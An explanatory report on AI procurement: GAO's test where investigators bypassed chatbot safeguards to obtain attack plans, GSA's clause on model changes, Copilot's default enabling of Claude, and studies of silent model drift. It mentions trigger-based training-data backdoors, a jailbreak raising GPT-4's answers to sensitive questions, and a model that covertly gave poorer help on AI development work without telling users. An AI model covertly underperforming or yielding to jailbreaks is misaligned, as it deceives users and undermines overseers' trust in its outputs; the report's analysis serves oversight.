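In April 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan an attack. They did not tell the developers, and they randomly assigned each chatbot to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reported that all four produced feasible plans in less than 12 hours.

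Every platform refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques. One company reviewed more than 300 of the prompts and told GAO that about a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to something less dangerous than the investigators wanted. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes GAO's Kevin Walsh as saying, "We got the nefarious information that we were after." GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander.

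The test shows that a determined user could defeat the safeguards of all four products, but not how often this would work. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), GAO ran the experiment once per platform and did not disclose which one produced which result, so the test cannot support a ranking. Anthropic also disputed the comparison between models. The information the chatbots provided was not new, although GAO judged that they had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. The test predates GPT-5.6, and all four companies say they have improved their products since.

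OpenAI announced its Moderate authorisation in the same month as the test. The two results are compatible because the authorisation concerned the security of the service. Few agencies need to worry about staff asking for bomb plans, but an agency that relies on a model's refusals to keep certain information from employees should expect some employees to get it anyway.

### Central testing and fitness for use

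Much of this work makes sense only if somebody does it once for everyone. Whether a model can help build a weapon does not depend on which department buys it, so thousands of separate reviews would mostly repeat each other. Few agencies employ people who can search for universal jailbreaks. Developers are also unlikely to give every procurement office a model without guardrails, and doing so would be dangerous.

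Central testing can also cover ordinary reliability. The GSA team behind USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' AI tools, reported running reliability tests before it awarded multi-year contracts, according to GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request*. Those tests could include only the models available at the time.

A central tester's weaknesses also affect everyone who relies on it. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Sources raised concerns about the center's independence. An agency that wants a neutral opinion of a model has reason to care who can pressure the testers.

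Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, objects to any reliance on general assurances when lives may depend on a system. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, the Pentagon did not explain how it had vetted the companies' models and said that it would assess their risks during prototyping. Khlaaf responded that independent assessment of a company's claims had always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems, to establish that a system is secure and fit for the use in question. Khlaaf doubted that the four models would meet the usual defence standards.

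Khlaaf thinks that trying a model out first does not remove the problem. If the military trains a model further on sensitive data, outsiders may be able to extract some of that data from its answers. Someone could also have tampered with the original training data so that the model misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears. Khlaaf sees a risk in office work too, because small errors in routine documents can accumulate and eventually reach an intelligence assessment or a military decision.

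Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, takes a position between the two. He is happy for staff to experiment, but wants operational use to be based on both the companies' test results and the government's own testing. The government may find it difficult to do that testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that staff cuts in 2025 had left the Pentagon's operational test office less able to carry out oversight, with more work than the remaining employees could handle and too little expertise for some programmes.

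Khlaaf's argument is hard to rebut for a model that helps choose targets, where central testing is no substitute. It is weaker for a model that drafts letters for a person to read before sending, where a short trial on real letters may be enough. For uses between these two, an agency has to trace where the model's output goes, and do so again when the model changes. It needs notice of the change and access to the developer's test results, and can ask for both in its contract.

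## The US government's contract clause on model changes

A single agency has little leverage when it asks a large supplier for notice of model changes or time to test a replacement. GSA has more because it negotiates contracts for much of the government. Since 19 October 2026, it has required a standard clause in its AI contracts, number 552.239-7001 in the GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR). The clause gives agencies time to try a successor before they lose access to the old model, notice of harmful changes, and the right to run their own tests. These rights are weakest when the contractor did not build the model, as is often the case when an agency buys through a hyperscaler.

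### Which contracts the clause covers

GSA issued the final wording on 28 September in memo RGO-2026-01. The memo is a class deviation, a departure from the published regulation for a whole category of contracts, and it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that contracting officers could use it immediately and add it to existing contracts at their discretion. An agency with an older contract therefore has to check whether anyone has added it.

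The clause applies when the government buys a large language model (LLM), a chatbot, an agent or a similar product in which the LLM is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause is automatically removed from a contract if only the contractor's internal systems use an LLM. It is also removed if the product has LLM functions that the contract does not require, that the government does not access and that no government data passes through. The clause therefore does not normally cover a consultancy that drafts its reports with a chatbot, though Wiley notes that a contracting officer can decide otherwise.

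The final text of the clause expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features, whereas the draft that GSA published in June exempted LLMs embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. A new model can reach staff through these tools without anyone at the agency ordering it.

The clause overrides conflicting terms in a supplier's standard agreement, including terms that a user accepts by clicking a button or just browsing a website. The June draft gave the clause this precedence by placing it in the highest-ranking part of the contract. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) pointed out the limits of that method. Many of the coalition's members, who sell to the government, are integrators that build services around another company's model. Signing GSA's clause makes an integrator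 liable under it but does not change the integrator's agreement with the model's developer.

### Time to test the successor

Paragraph (i) applies when a contractor is about to discontinue or replace a model that an agency uses. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to provide the successor and its documentation while the old model is still running. The minimum period is 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.

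The overlap lets an agency compare the two models on the same work. For example, a benefits agency could run last month's letters through both and examine the summaries that differ. Once the old model is no longer available, the agency can compare the new model's summaries only with the old ones it saved.

Which period applies may depend on how the developer numbers the new version. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), GSA's March draft, contained the same two periods but did not define a major or minor version. GPT-5.6 looks like a minor step from GPT-5.5, but OpenAI measured differences in behaviour between them. Fifteen days is a short time for an agency to find out whether such differences affect its work.

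Zava warns buyers not to read "reasonable efforts" as a guarantee of access. A contractor that makes a sensible attempt to arrange the overlap but fails has probably complied, even if the agency gets a shorter overlap or none. Zava also describes no right to keep the old model if its successor performs badly. The agency can refuse the replacement, but it may then have no model.

The evaluation period also starts only when a model is being replaced. Hosting platforms usually add new models alongside existing ones, which does not start the period. If a platform turns new models on by default, staff could use one for months before the clause gives the agency any time to evaluate it.

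### Notice of harmful changes and the right to test

A contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that makes a model's outputs more biased, weakens its guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes it less truthful or less effective. The notice must describe the change and its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and any negative effects the contractor found. The duty applies even if the model keeps its name and the supplier doesn't announce a new version.

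The seven days start when the contractor identifies the problem, which may be long after the change. A contractor that does little testing may never identify one. The duty also covers only changes for the worse. A model could become much better at operating other software without becoming less truthful or less guarded, but an agency that gives it access to case files would want to know about the change.

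Paragraph (j) lets agencies test the system themselves instead of depending on the contractor's vigilance. The government may run automated benchmarks on the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for government users, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools and interfaces for this. Testing the deployed system is better than testing the model alone, because a government service adds its own instructions, filters and restrictions, such as the limits on web search in ChatGPT's government version.

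The government chooses what to measure. The clause lists bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and leaves room for other factors. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that, under the June draft, officials had to show a contractor the benchmarks only if they cited biased AI as the reason for acting against it. Keeping a benchmark secret prevents developers from training a model to pass it. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted GSA to use widely available evaluation methods instead of undisclosed standards. This objection is reasonable, since a supplier can hardly correct a failure on a test it has never seen.

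Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that testing models for bias is desirable. But McSherry found the phrase about ideological content too vague, and feared that officials could use it to reject suppliers whose models produce answers the officials dislike.

If a test goes badly, the government can suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problems. This is a strong formal power, but an agency will hesitate to use it once its daily casework depends on the model. The clause also doesn't require agencies to run tests.

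### When another company controls the retirement

The 30-day and 15-day periods apply only when the contractor controls when the old model is retired. If a third party controls the retirement, there is no minimum period. Zava reports that the contractor then only has to notify the agency within five business days of receiving the third party's notice and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available.

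Lawyers generally consider "best efforts" a more demanding promise than "reasonable efforts", although American courts do not treat the two consistently. In this clause, the stronger phrase may secure less, because the contractor is promising to try to get something another company controls.

The exception probably covers much of hosting platforms' business. If an agency uses GPT-5.5 under a direct contract with OpenAI, the contractor sets the retirement date and must make reasonable efforts to provide the whole window. If the agency uses the same model through Amazon or an integrator, and OpenAI's decision forces the contractor to retire it, the agency may get only a forwarded notice. An agency that buys through a cloud supplier therefore avoids a new supplier relationship but loses part of its protection.

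The final clause's definition of a subcontractor supports the same conclusion. Contractors must pass the clause's duties down to subcontractors that develop, deploy or run the LLM, but a company counts as a subcontractor only if it processes, transmits or handles government data. If an agency uses GPT-6 Astra through Amazon without sharing data with OpenAI, OpenAI would seem to fall outside the definition, even though it knows the most about what has changed in the model.

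Bruce Andrews of Nvidia had argued for this approach during the summer, writing that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The principle is sound for data protection, since a developer that never receives the data cannot leak it. It works less well for changes in a model's behaviour, because the company required to give notice may have to learn of the change from another company that has no obligation to report it.

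There is still a fair case for the exception. An integrator cannot make Anthropic keep an old model running, and if GSA held integrators liable for other companies' schedules, some would stop bidding and the rest would charge for the risk. Zava advises buyers to ask for the developer's original notice and the contractor's proposed migration dates, which would at least show how much of the available time the contractor had used.

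### The retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5

According to Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, and recommended Sonnet 5.5 instead. The retiring version's full name includes the date 29 September 2025. Version pinning lets customers request a fixed, dated version of a model instead of whichever is current, but it does not keep a model available after its retirement date. Customers who pinned this version could have used it for about fourteen months.

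Anthropic gave 61 days' notice. Suppose an agency was using this version through an integrator, under a contract that already contained the clause, and the integrator received Anthropic's notice the day it went out.

| Date in 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 30 September | Anthropic notifies developers |
| Wednesday 7 October | Last day for the integrator to tell the agency |
| Saturday 31 October | Latest start for a 30-day evaluation |
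| Sunday 15 November | Latest start for a 15-day evaluation |
| Monday 30 November | Anthropic retires the model |

The agency had 31 days from Anthropic's notice to prepare for a full evaluation, or 24 if the integrator took all five business days to pass the notice on. Because 31 October was a Saturday, most offices would have needed to begin on the Friday.

An evaluation that began on 31 October would have finished on 29 November, the day before the old model was withdrawn, leaving no time to act on a bad result. An agency that needed two weeks to adapt its software or find a different model should have started the evaluation by 17 October, ten days after the last date on which it might have heard the news.

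So the agency has to do most of the preparation before any notice arrives. It needs test cases drawn from its own work and an agreed way of judging the answers. It also needs to know which address its software can call to reach the successor while the old model is still available. Zava suggests comparing acceptable answers, failed tasks, response time and the cost of each completed task, and says that without a test suite "an evaluation window is just a countdown". To test an agent that changes records, the agency also needs a copy of its case system where mistakes do no harm. Someone must also have the authority to reject the successor.

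Agencies also need to check whether their testing tools will remain available. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals dashboard and API, which developers use to evaluate models, to shut down on the same day, 30 November. An agency that had built its tests there would have had to move them in the same weeks it needed to run them.

Anthropic's notice period was about twice the 30-day overlap that GSA wants for a major version. A developer that gives two months' notice can offer the full overlap without changing its schedule, provided the successor is already on sale. Given these dates, the more likely obstacle is that an agency has no tests ready.

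### From the March draft to the final text

GSA circulated a first draft in January 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The March draft followed, and GSA released a version for formal public comment on 17 June. The March draft applied to AI capabilities in general, banned foreign AI components outright, and made the contractor responsible for the compliance of every company that provided, operated or licensed the AI system. It also barred the system from refusing a task because of the supplier's own policies.

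The ban on refusals, which GSA dropped in June, would have made it harder to rely on earlier tests. If a supplier had complied by loosening the safeguards for government users, test results from the commercial version would no longer have described the product agencies were using.

The provisions on changing models were revised less. The March draft already had the same 30-day and 15-day periods as the June version, the same qualification about reasonable effort, and the seven-day notice of harmful changes. The law firm PilieroMazza nevertheless called the June evaluation window "far less burdensome" than the earlier one.

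The March draft required a contractor to give 30 days' warning before adding a new service provider or materially changing an existing one. The June draft, as Pullin and colleagues describe it, required the same warning before a contractor added, replaced or materially changed an LLM. Agencies would have had a month's notice of additions that FedRAMP lets providers report afterwards. Neither Will nor Zava mentions this duty in describing the final clause. If GSA removed it, the contract gives agencies no warning when a model is added without replacing another, so they should ask for that warning when they place an order.

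Industry complained mainly that the June draft gave duties to companies that could not carry them out. The Business Software Alliance wrote that contractors have no way to "flow up" requirements to the developers of LLMs, who control most of what the clause regulates. It asked GSA to limit the clause to developers and to revise the change notices. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wanted protection for contractors whose LLM provider refused to cooperate or to disclose information. Speakers at a July listening session objected that the clause overrode standard commercial licences, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Palantir, which sells data analysis software to the government, called on GSA to withdraw the rule.

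These complaints deserve some weight, although they came from companies with an interest in lighter duties. An integrator without access to a model's training cannot report why the model's behaviour changed. The exception for third-party retirements, which was not in the March draft, gives integrators part of the relief they asked for. But GSA did not accept the proposal to regulate only developers. It removed the June draft's separate definitions for developers, operators, integrators and service providers, and tied the duties to the handling of government data.

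The final text also caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning the system at 25 per cent of the value of the affected order when GSA terminates a contract for cause. It mostly replaces a requirement to follow "unbiased AI principles" with one to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the model prioritises accuracy and indicates uncertainty.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted that change with "Hallelujah". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, also welcomed the shorter version but thought officials could still use the new wording to put political pressure on suppliers. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but also several provisions that could discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

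### Whether a FedRAMP authorisation settles data separation

The June draft contained a small case of trust inheritance. A contractor has to keep government data logically separate from other customers' data, meaning that software keeps them apart even when they share machines. In the March draft, the contractor had to show this through measures such as access controls, labels or encryption, together with continuous monitoring. According to PilieroMazza, the June draft added that a contractor would satisfy the duty by continuing to comply with the applicable FedRAMP authorisation level.

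It is unclear whether the final clause keeps this shortcut, because Will and Zava do not mention it in their description. An agency should therefore check its own contract for the wording before accepting a FedRAMP certificate as proof of separation. The contract language deferred to FedRAMP even before June, since the March draft gave FedRAMP's procedures priority if they conflicted with the contract's rules for reporting security incidents.

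The Business Software Alliance wanted the clause to align explicitly with FedRAMP and the Defense Department's equivalent, to avoid duplicated effort. Inheriting approval in this way would be well founded, because the separation of customers' data depends on the hosting service.

In the June draft, the shortcut applied only to separation. A contractor with a FedRAMP authorisation still had to make reasonable efforts to provide the successor for testing and to report any change that made the model less truthful. The draft also required contractors to give notice of FedRAMP changes, so an agency relying on the shortcut could have noticed if the authorisation was no longer valid.

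## Microsoft 365 Copilot and the addition of Anthropic's models

Many organisations have acquired Anthropic's Claude without ordering it, because Microsoft added it to office software they already paid for. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Word, Excel and Microsoft's other workplace programs, and its default models come from OpenAI. Microsoft first offered Claude in September 2025 as an option that customers had to turn on. On 9 December 2026 it will turn Claude on for organisations in the UK, the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA: Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) that have not made a choice.

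### From an option to a default

Under the 2025 arrangement, an administrator who wanted Claude had to accept Anthropic's own commercial terms and data processing agreement. Microsoft then made Anthropic a subprocessor, a company that handles customer data for the customer's supplier. Microsoft said a new switch for Anthropic's models appeared in the administration pages on 8 December 2025 and took effect on 7 January 2026. The switch was on by default for most commercial customers. Those with concerns about data processing had until 7 January to opt out, according to UC Today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot to Enable Anthropic Models by Default*.

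The switch was off by default in the EU, EFTA and the UK, and organisations there that had already accepted Anthropic's terms had to opt in again. Anthropic's processing fell outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and EFTA. Government clouds had no switch because Microsoft had no FedRAMP certification for the Claude models in Copilot. Microsoft later scheduled an opt-in for the Government Community Cloud, one of its services for US public bodies, with the setting due in July 2026 and the models in August.

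Microsoft began to narrow the European exception in the spring. In a notice that cloudscout.one's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* (2026) dates to 3 April, Microsoft announced that it would turn Claude on in Excel and PowerPoint on 4 May, with processing outside the boundary, unless an administrator opted out. In the full text, which appears in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, Microsoft promised not to store customer data outside the boundary and to encrypt it in transit. But under Microsoft's 30 April notice about editing Word documents, *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Claude stayed off in the countries covered by the exception unless an administrator enabled it.

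The position changed again in November. On 5 November, Lamanna (2026), the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that processing for customers in the EU and EFTA would move inside the boundary by the end of the year. Lamanna added that Claude was off by default there. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) told administrators that the default would change on 9 December.

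Claude will be on by default for British customers, but without the new data commitment. The UK is outside the EU Data Boundary, and Microsoft has not announced an equivalent for it, according to ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* that Anthropic processes British customers' data in the United States. Moving Claude into the boundary therefore answers the main data objection to turning it on in the EU, but not in the UK.

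### What an administrator sees and can do

Microsoft announces these changes in the Message Center, a list of notices inside the Microsoft 365 administration pages. Administrators had 30 days between when the switch appeared in December 2025 and when it took effect, and 31 days in the spring. The notice for 9 December also gives them about a month.

Administrators control access to Anthropic's models in the Copilot settings, on a page called "AI providers operating as Microsoft subprocessors". The page offers three options: all users, no users, or specific users and groups. Microsoft is retiring a fourth option, which allowed Claude only in Copilot inside the Office apps. What happens on 9 December depends on the setting in place then.

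| Setting before 9 December 2026 | Result in the UK, EU and EFTA |
|---|---|
| No selection | Claude comes on for all users |
| Microsoft 365 apps only | Claude comes on for all users |
| Specific users and groups | No change in who has access |
| All users | No change in who has access |
| No users | Claude stays off |

Administrators can still turn Claude off after that date. By then, though, staff may already have sent it documents.

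Microsoft says that Copilot displays a label when it is using Claude, and that people who build agents in Copilot Studio must select the model themselves. Employees have less choice in the Office apps, where Microsoft says the setting allows Copilot to use Claude by default when it writes or revises content.

In January, Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, wrote that customers who turned Claude off would keep the existing Copilot features, which ran on OpenAI's models, but lose Anthropic's agents for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, for which Microsoft had no substitute. reshmee.netlify.app's *How to Enable Anthropic AI Models in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes how another feature, Copilot Cowork, stopped working in an EU account because Claude was off by default. As Microsoft builds more features on Claude, cautious administrators will find it harder to keep Claude off.

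### How silence becomes approval

Suppose a Dutch housing association received the April notice but has never opened the settings page. By default, Claude was off in its Copilot in January 2026, has been on in Excel and PowerPoint since 4 May, and will be on in the rest of Copilot from 9 December. Nobody at the association will have decided on either change.

A second association may have looked at the page in January, seen that Claude was off, and decided to leave it that way without selecting anything. Microsoft will treat both associations the same on 9 December, because only an explicit choice of "no users" counts as a refusal.

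Retiring the apps-only option goes further, because it can override an organisation's deliberate choice to limit Claude to spreadsheets and presentations. Claude will become available to that organisation across Copilot unless someone makes a new choice. Other organisations have the apps-only setting simply because Microsoft turned it on in May, so for them the December change applies a second default on top of the first.

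Organisations that never consider the setting will keep the default, and if that is "off", their staff go without a tool the employer has paid for. Microsoft also gives notice before the change, which FedRAMP does not require for an ordinary model addition. A month's notice is enough for an organisation that has someone reading the Message Center and a procedure for acting on what it announces. Smaller organisations may have neither, and they are the most likely to end up with Microsoft's default.

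### What subprocessor status changes

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a customer can give its supplier general permission in advance to bring in other companies as subprocessors. The supplier must then announce each new subprocessor so that the customer can object. It must also bind the subprocessor to the same data protection duties, and it remains liable to the customer if the subprocessor fails to meet them. UK law has equivalent rules.

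Copilot's switch gives the right to object to a subprocessor some practical value, because an administrator can refuse Anthropic and keep Copilot. Without the switch, a customer who objects may have to either accept the subprocessor or leave the service. Microsoft automatically notifies Microsoft 365 administrators in the UK and the European Economic Area when it updates its list of subprocessors, but customers elsewhere have to sign up for notifications.

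Once Anthropic became a subprocessor, Microsoft's product terms and data protection agreement covered the use of Claude in Copilot. So did its Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against copyright claims over what the AI produces. These terms improve on a separate contract with Anthropic. They determine who may handle a document, for what purpose, and who answers for a breach, but they don't establish whether Claude summarises the document correctly.

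The main switch also has administrators approve Anthropic as a company rather than a specific version of Claude, so later versions can arrive under the same approval.

The exception is some of Anthropic's advanced models, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, whose data Anthropic keeps, mostly for up to 30 days. According to Microsoft, Anthropic acts as an independent processor under its own terms for these models, not as Microsoft's subprocessor, and they stay off everywhere until an administrator enables them separately. *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees* (Okemwa, 2026) reports that Microsoft temporarily barred its employees from using Fable 5 because sensitive information might be exposed in Anthropic's systems.

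The exception covers some of the most capable Claude models because of where their data goes rather than how capable they are. Anthropic retains the data to detect misuse, including the use of stolen passwords, which is hard to spot without monitoring traffic. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that would keep the data in storage controlled by the customer. The announcement lists Microsoft Foundry among the supported services but not Copilot. If a similar arrangement were extended to Copilot, Microsoft would lose its stated reason for a separate switch, and the models could move under the general default without anyone having examined their behaviour.

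### One contract and a choice of models

Microsoft argues that customers should not have to give up their data commitments to get a better model. Lamanna describes Copilot as "one governed experience" in which employees can choose a model for each task under the same security rules and administrative controls. Microsoft does not use customers' data to train foundation models, and administrators decide who has access. The best model for a job can change within months, so an organisation that needed a new contract each time would often be using a model that was no longer the best.

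The product's history supports this argument. When Claude was available only under Anthropic's terms, customers had to read a second set of legal documents and keep track of which set applied to each request. Office 365 for IT Pros, an independent publication for administrators, had criticized the original launch, which seemed rushed. Its *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) identified Anthropic's subprocessor status as the big change, because Microsoft's data protection standards would now apply. A small charity has little chance of negotiating such terms with Anthropic, but it gets the terms Microsoft negotiated for all its customers.

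A choice of models also makes customers less dependent on one developer. Directions on Microsoft says Microsoft is moving from relying on a single partner to a platform with several suppliers. A customer who finds that Claude handles long contracts better than OpenAI's model can switch to Claude without buying another product.

These points make a good case for offering Claude under Microsoft's contract, but a weaker one for turning it on where nobody has asked for it, because an organisation could have the same contract, commitments and choice with Claude off by default. Having it on by default mainly saves effort for customers who would have said yes, and increases use of the feature. Microsoft can reasonably want both, but the increased use partly benefits Microsoft rather than its customers.

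### Objections from administrators and advisers

The published objections come mostly from administrators, analysts and consultants. No data protection authority appears to have objected publicly to the defaults, but this is weak evidence of whether regulators accept them, since regulators usually act on complaints or investigations that take far longer than a month.

Most of the criticism concerns where requests are processed. Directions on Microsoft explained in the June version of its analysis that a request to Claude left Microsoft's Azure cloud for Anthropic's servers at Amazon or Google, mainly in the United States. The firm had warned in January that this might breach some organisations' internal policies or regulatory duties. A customer that had chosen Copilot because it already trusted Microsoft's cloud could therefore be sending documents to a rival cloud. For EU customers, the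 move into the boundary should resolve the complaint about which country requests are processed in, but not necessarily the one about which company runs the servers.

European organisations must write a data protection impact assessment before they process personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. *Anthropic Becomes Microsoft Subprocessor*, published on joselugo-website.pages.dev, argues that an assessment of Copilot is now incomplete if it does not mention Anthropic. The author sells compliance services and so has an interest in finding gaps. The argument does not apply to organisations that have kept Claude off, but it is sound for those that have it on, because an assessment that lists only Microsoft and OpenAI no longer describes their data flow accurately.

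Jersey Finance's *Anthropic Comes to Microsoft 365 Copilot* says that software increasingly selects the model for employees, who used to choose it themselves, and that this changes how organisations have to think about governance. A rule that staff may use only approved models has little effect if they cannot tell in advance which model will answer.

### What a careful reviewer would examine again

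Most of an earlier Copilot review would remain valid after Claude is added. Employees sign in the same way, and Microsoft's contract still applies. The reviewer should focus on where the data now goes, which company operates the servers there, and whether Anthropic keeps any of it.

erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026) reports that processing inside the EU boundary becomes available in early December, and Microsoft says it will then move existing users over. The default changes on a fixed date, so an organisation that may process data only within the EU should choose "no users" until Microsoft confirms that the move is complete for its account. British organisations, and those with offices in several regions, need to find out separately where their data will be processed.

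The model also needs its own test. A finance department could ask Claude and the OpenAI model to make the same corrections to twenty old spreadsheets, then have someone who knows the accounts mark the results. Copilot's terms don't include the period for testing a successor model that GSA's clause provides, but Claude can be enabled for a specific group, so the department can run a trial before everyone else gets access.

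After the trial, the department would want to trace errors back to the model that made them. In late 2025, Office 365 for IT Pros examined the audit records for Researcher, the Copilot agent that compiles reports, and found that it took "intuition (or guesswork)" to tell Claude's work from the OpenAI model's. Microsoft may have improved the records since. A reviewer can check by running the same request through each model and comparing the audit entries.

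## Experiments on changes behind an unchanged model name

An audit entry identifies the model that wrote an answer only by name, and the provider can change what runs behind that name without telling anyone. A department's trial therefore shows only how the service behaved at the time. Since 2023, researchers have developed ways to detect such changes from outside, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of changes that went wrong.

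### What can change, and what version pinning fixes

A hosted model consists of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the software that runs them. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, produces new weights. Quantisation stores the weights less precisely so that the model needs less hardware, but sometimes reduces quality. A provider can also edit the system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's request), adjust the safety filters, or send some requests to a different model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) adds that a model's behaviour can change because of infrastructure, such as a different type of chip or a routing error that sends requests to a badly configured server.

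Version pinning normally fixes the weights, but it does much less about everything else.

| What changes | Whether pinning prevents it |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, until the provider retires the version |
| Compression | Only if the provider treats numerical precision as part of the version |
| Routing to another model | Only while the provider honours the pinned name |
| System prompt | No, if the provider's product adds the prompt |
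| Safety filters | Generally not |
| Faults in serving software | No |

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, openly redirected a model name to a different model. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) reported that from 14 September requests for V4 Pro would go to the smaller V4.1 Flash. Customers would pay about a third of the old price for output, and Flash performed better in DeepSeek's own tests. But anyone who had validated V4 Pro for a task would get Flash without changing any code. If the old name had stopped working instead, customers would have faced an interruption, but they would have had to choose a replacement.

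In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding tool, to keep final answers under about 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. A broader set of tests then showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction after four days. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two earlier mistakes in the same tool: a lower default level of reasoning, and a bug that made Claude forget why it had taken earlier steps. None of the three affected customers who called the models through the API.

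Suppliers can also use filters to weaken answers deliberately. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave deliberately poorer help with some advanced AI development work and did not tell the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the 319-page system card disclosed this and that Anthropic estimated it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Researchers protested, and Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy the next day. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that flagged requests would visibly fall back to the older Opus 4.8 and that API customers would get a reason for each refusal. A customer may still get a different model from the one it approved, but it can now tell when that happens.

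### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the answers of the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the same questions. OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots, so the comparison shows what customers who had not pinned one could experience. GPT-4's results changed sharply on most tasks.

| Task for GPT-4 | Measure | March 2023 | June 2023 |
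|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime from composite numbers | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers", an arithmetic puzzle | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Easy programming problems | Code passed as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
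| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

On visual puzzles, the eighth task, both models improved by about two percentage points. GPT-3.5 often moved in the opposite direction from GPT-4, rising from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent on the prime number task, for example. An average can hide changes. On the medical exam, GPT-4's score fell by only about four points, but 12.2 per cent of its answers were different, because the June version corrected some old errors and made new ones.

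The prime number result drew the most criticism. The first version of the study used only primes, and GPT-4's score on them fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. A model that always answers "prime" would get full marks on such a test. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critical essay, reported a further test on 500 composite numbers. The March version almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version that it was composite. The essay concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that the study had not shown a loss of ability.

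Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites, which produced the figures in the table. The June version called 98.7 per cent of all the numbers composite (the paper gives the sum of its two figures as 99.7), which supports the critics. The March version's score of 84 per cent is weak evidence that it could test for primes. The critics had removed composites with small factors, but Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of these are even, and GPT-4 could easily recognise an even number.

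The programming result has a similar explanation. In June, GPT-4 wrapped its code in formatting marks, so the website that checked the solutions rejected them. When the researchers removed the extra text, the pass rate was 52 per cent for the March version and 70 per cent for the June version. GPT-4 had become better at programming but worse at following the instruction to supply only code. The formatting marks would still have broken any customer's software that ran the code automatically, and the critical essay accepts that a change in behaviour can do as much practical damage as a loss of ability.

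Pinning the March version would have avoided that failure, but it would also have preserved that version's weaknesses. When the researchers used a popular jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 78 per cent of the sensitive questions in March and 31 per cent in June. Pinning would also have been temporary, because OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months at the time.

### How model equality testing works

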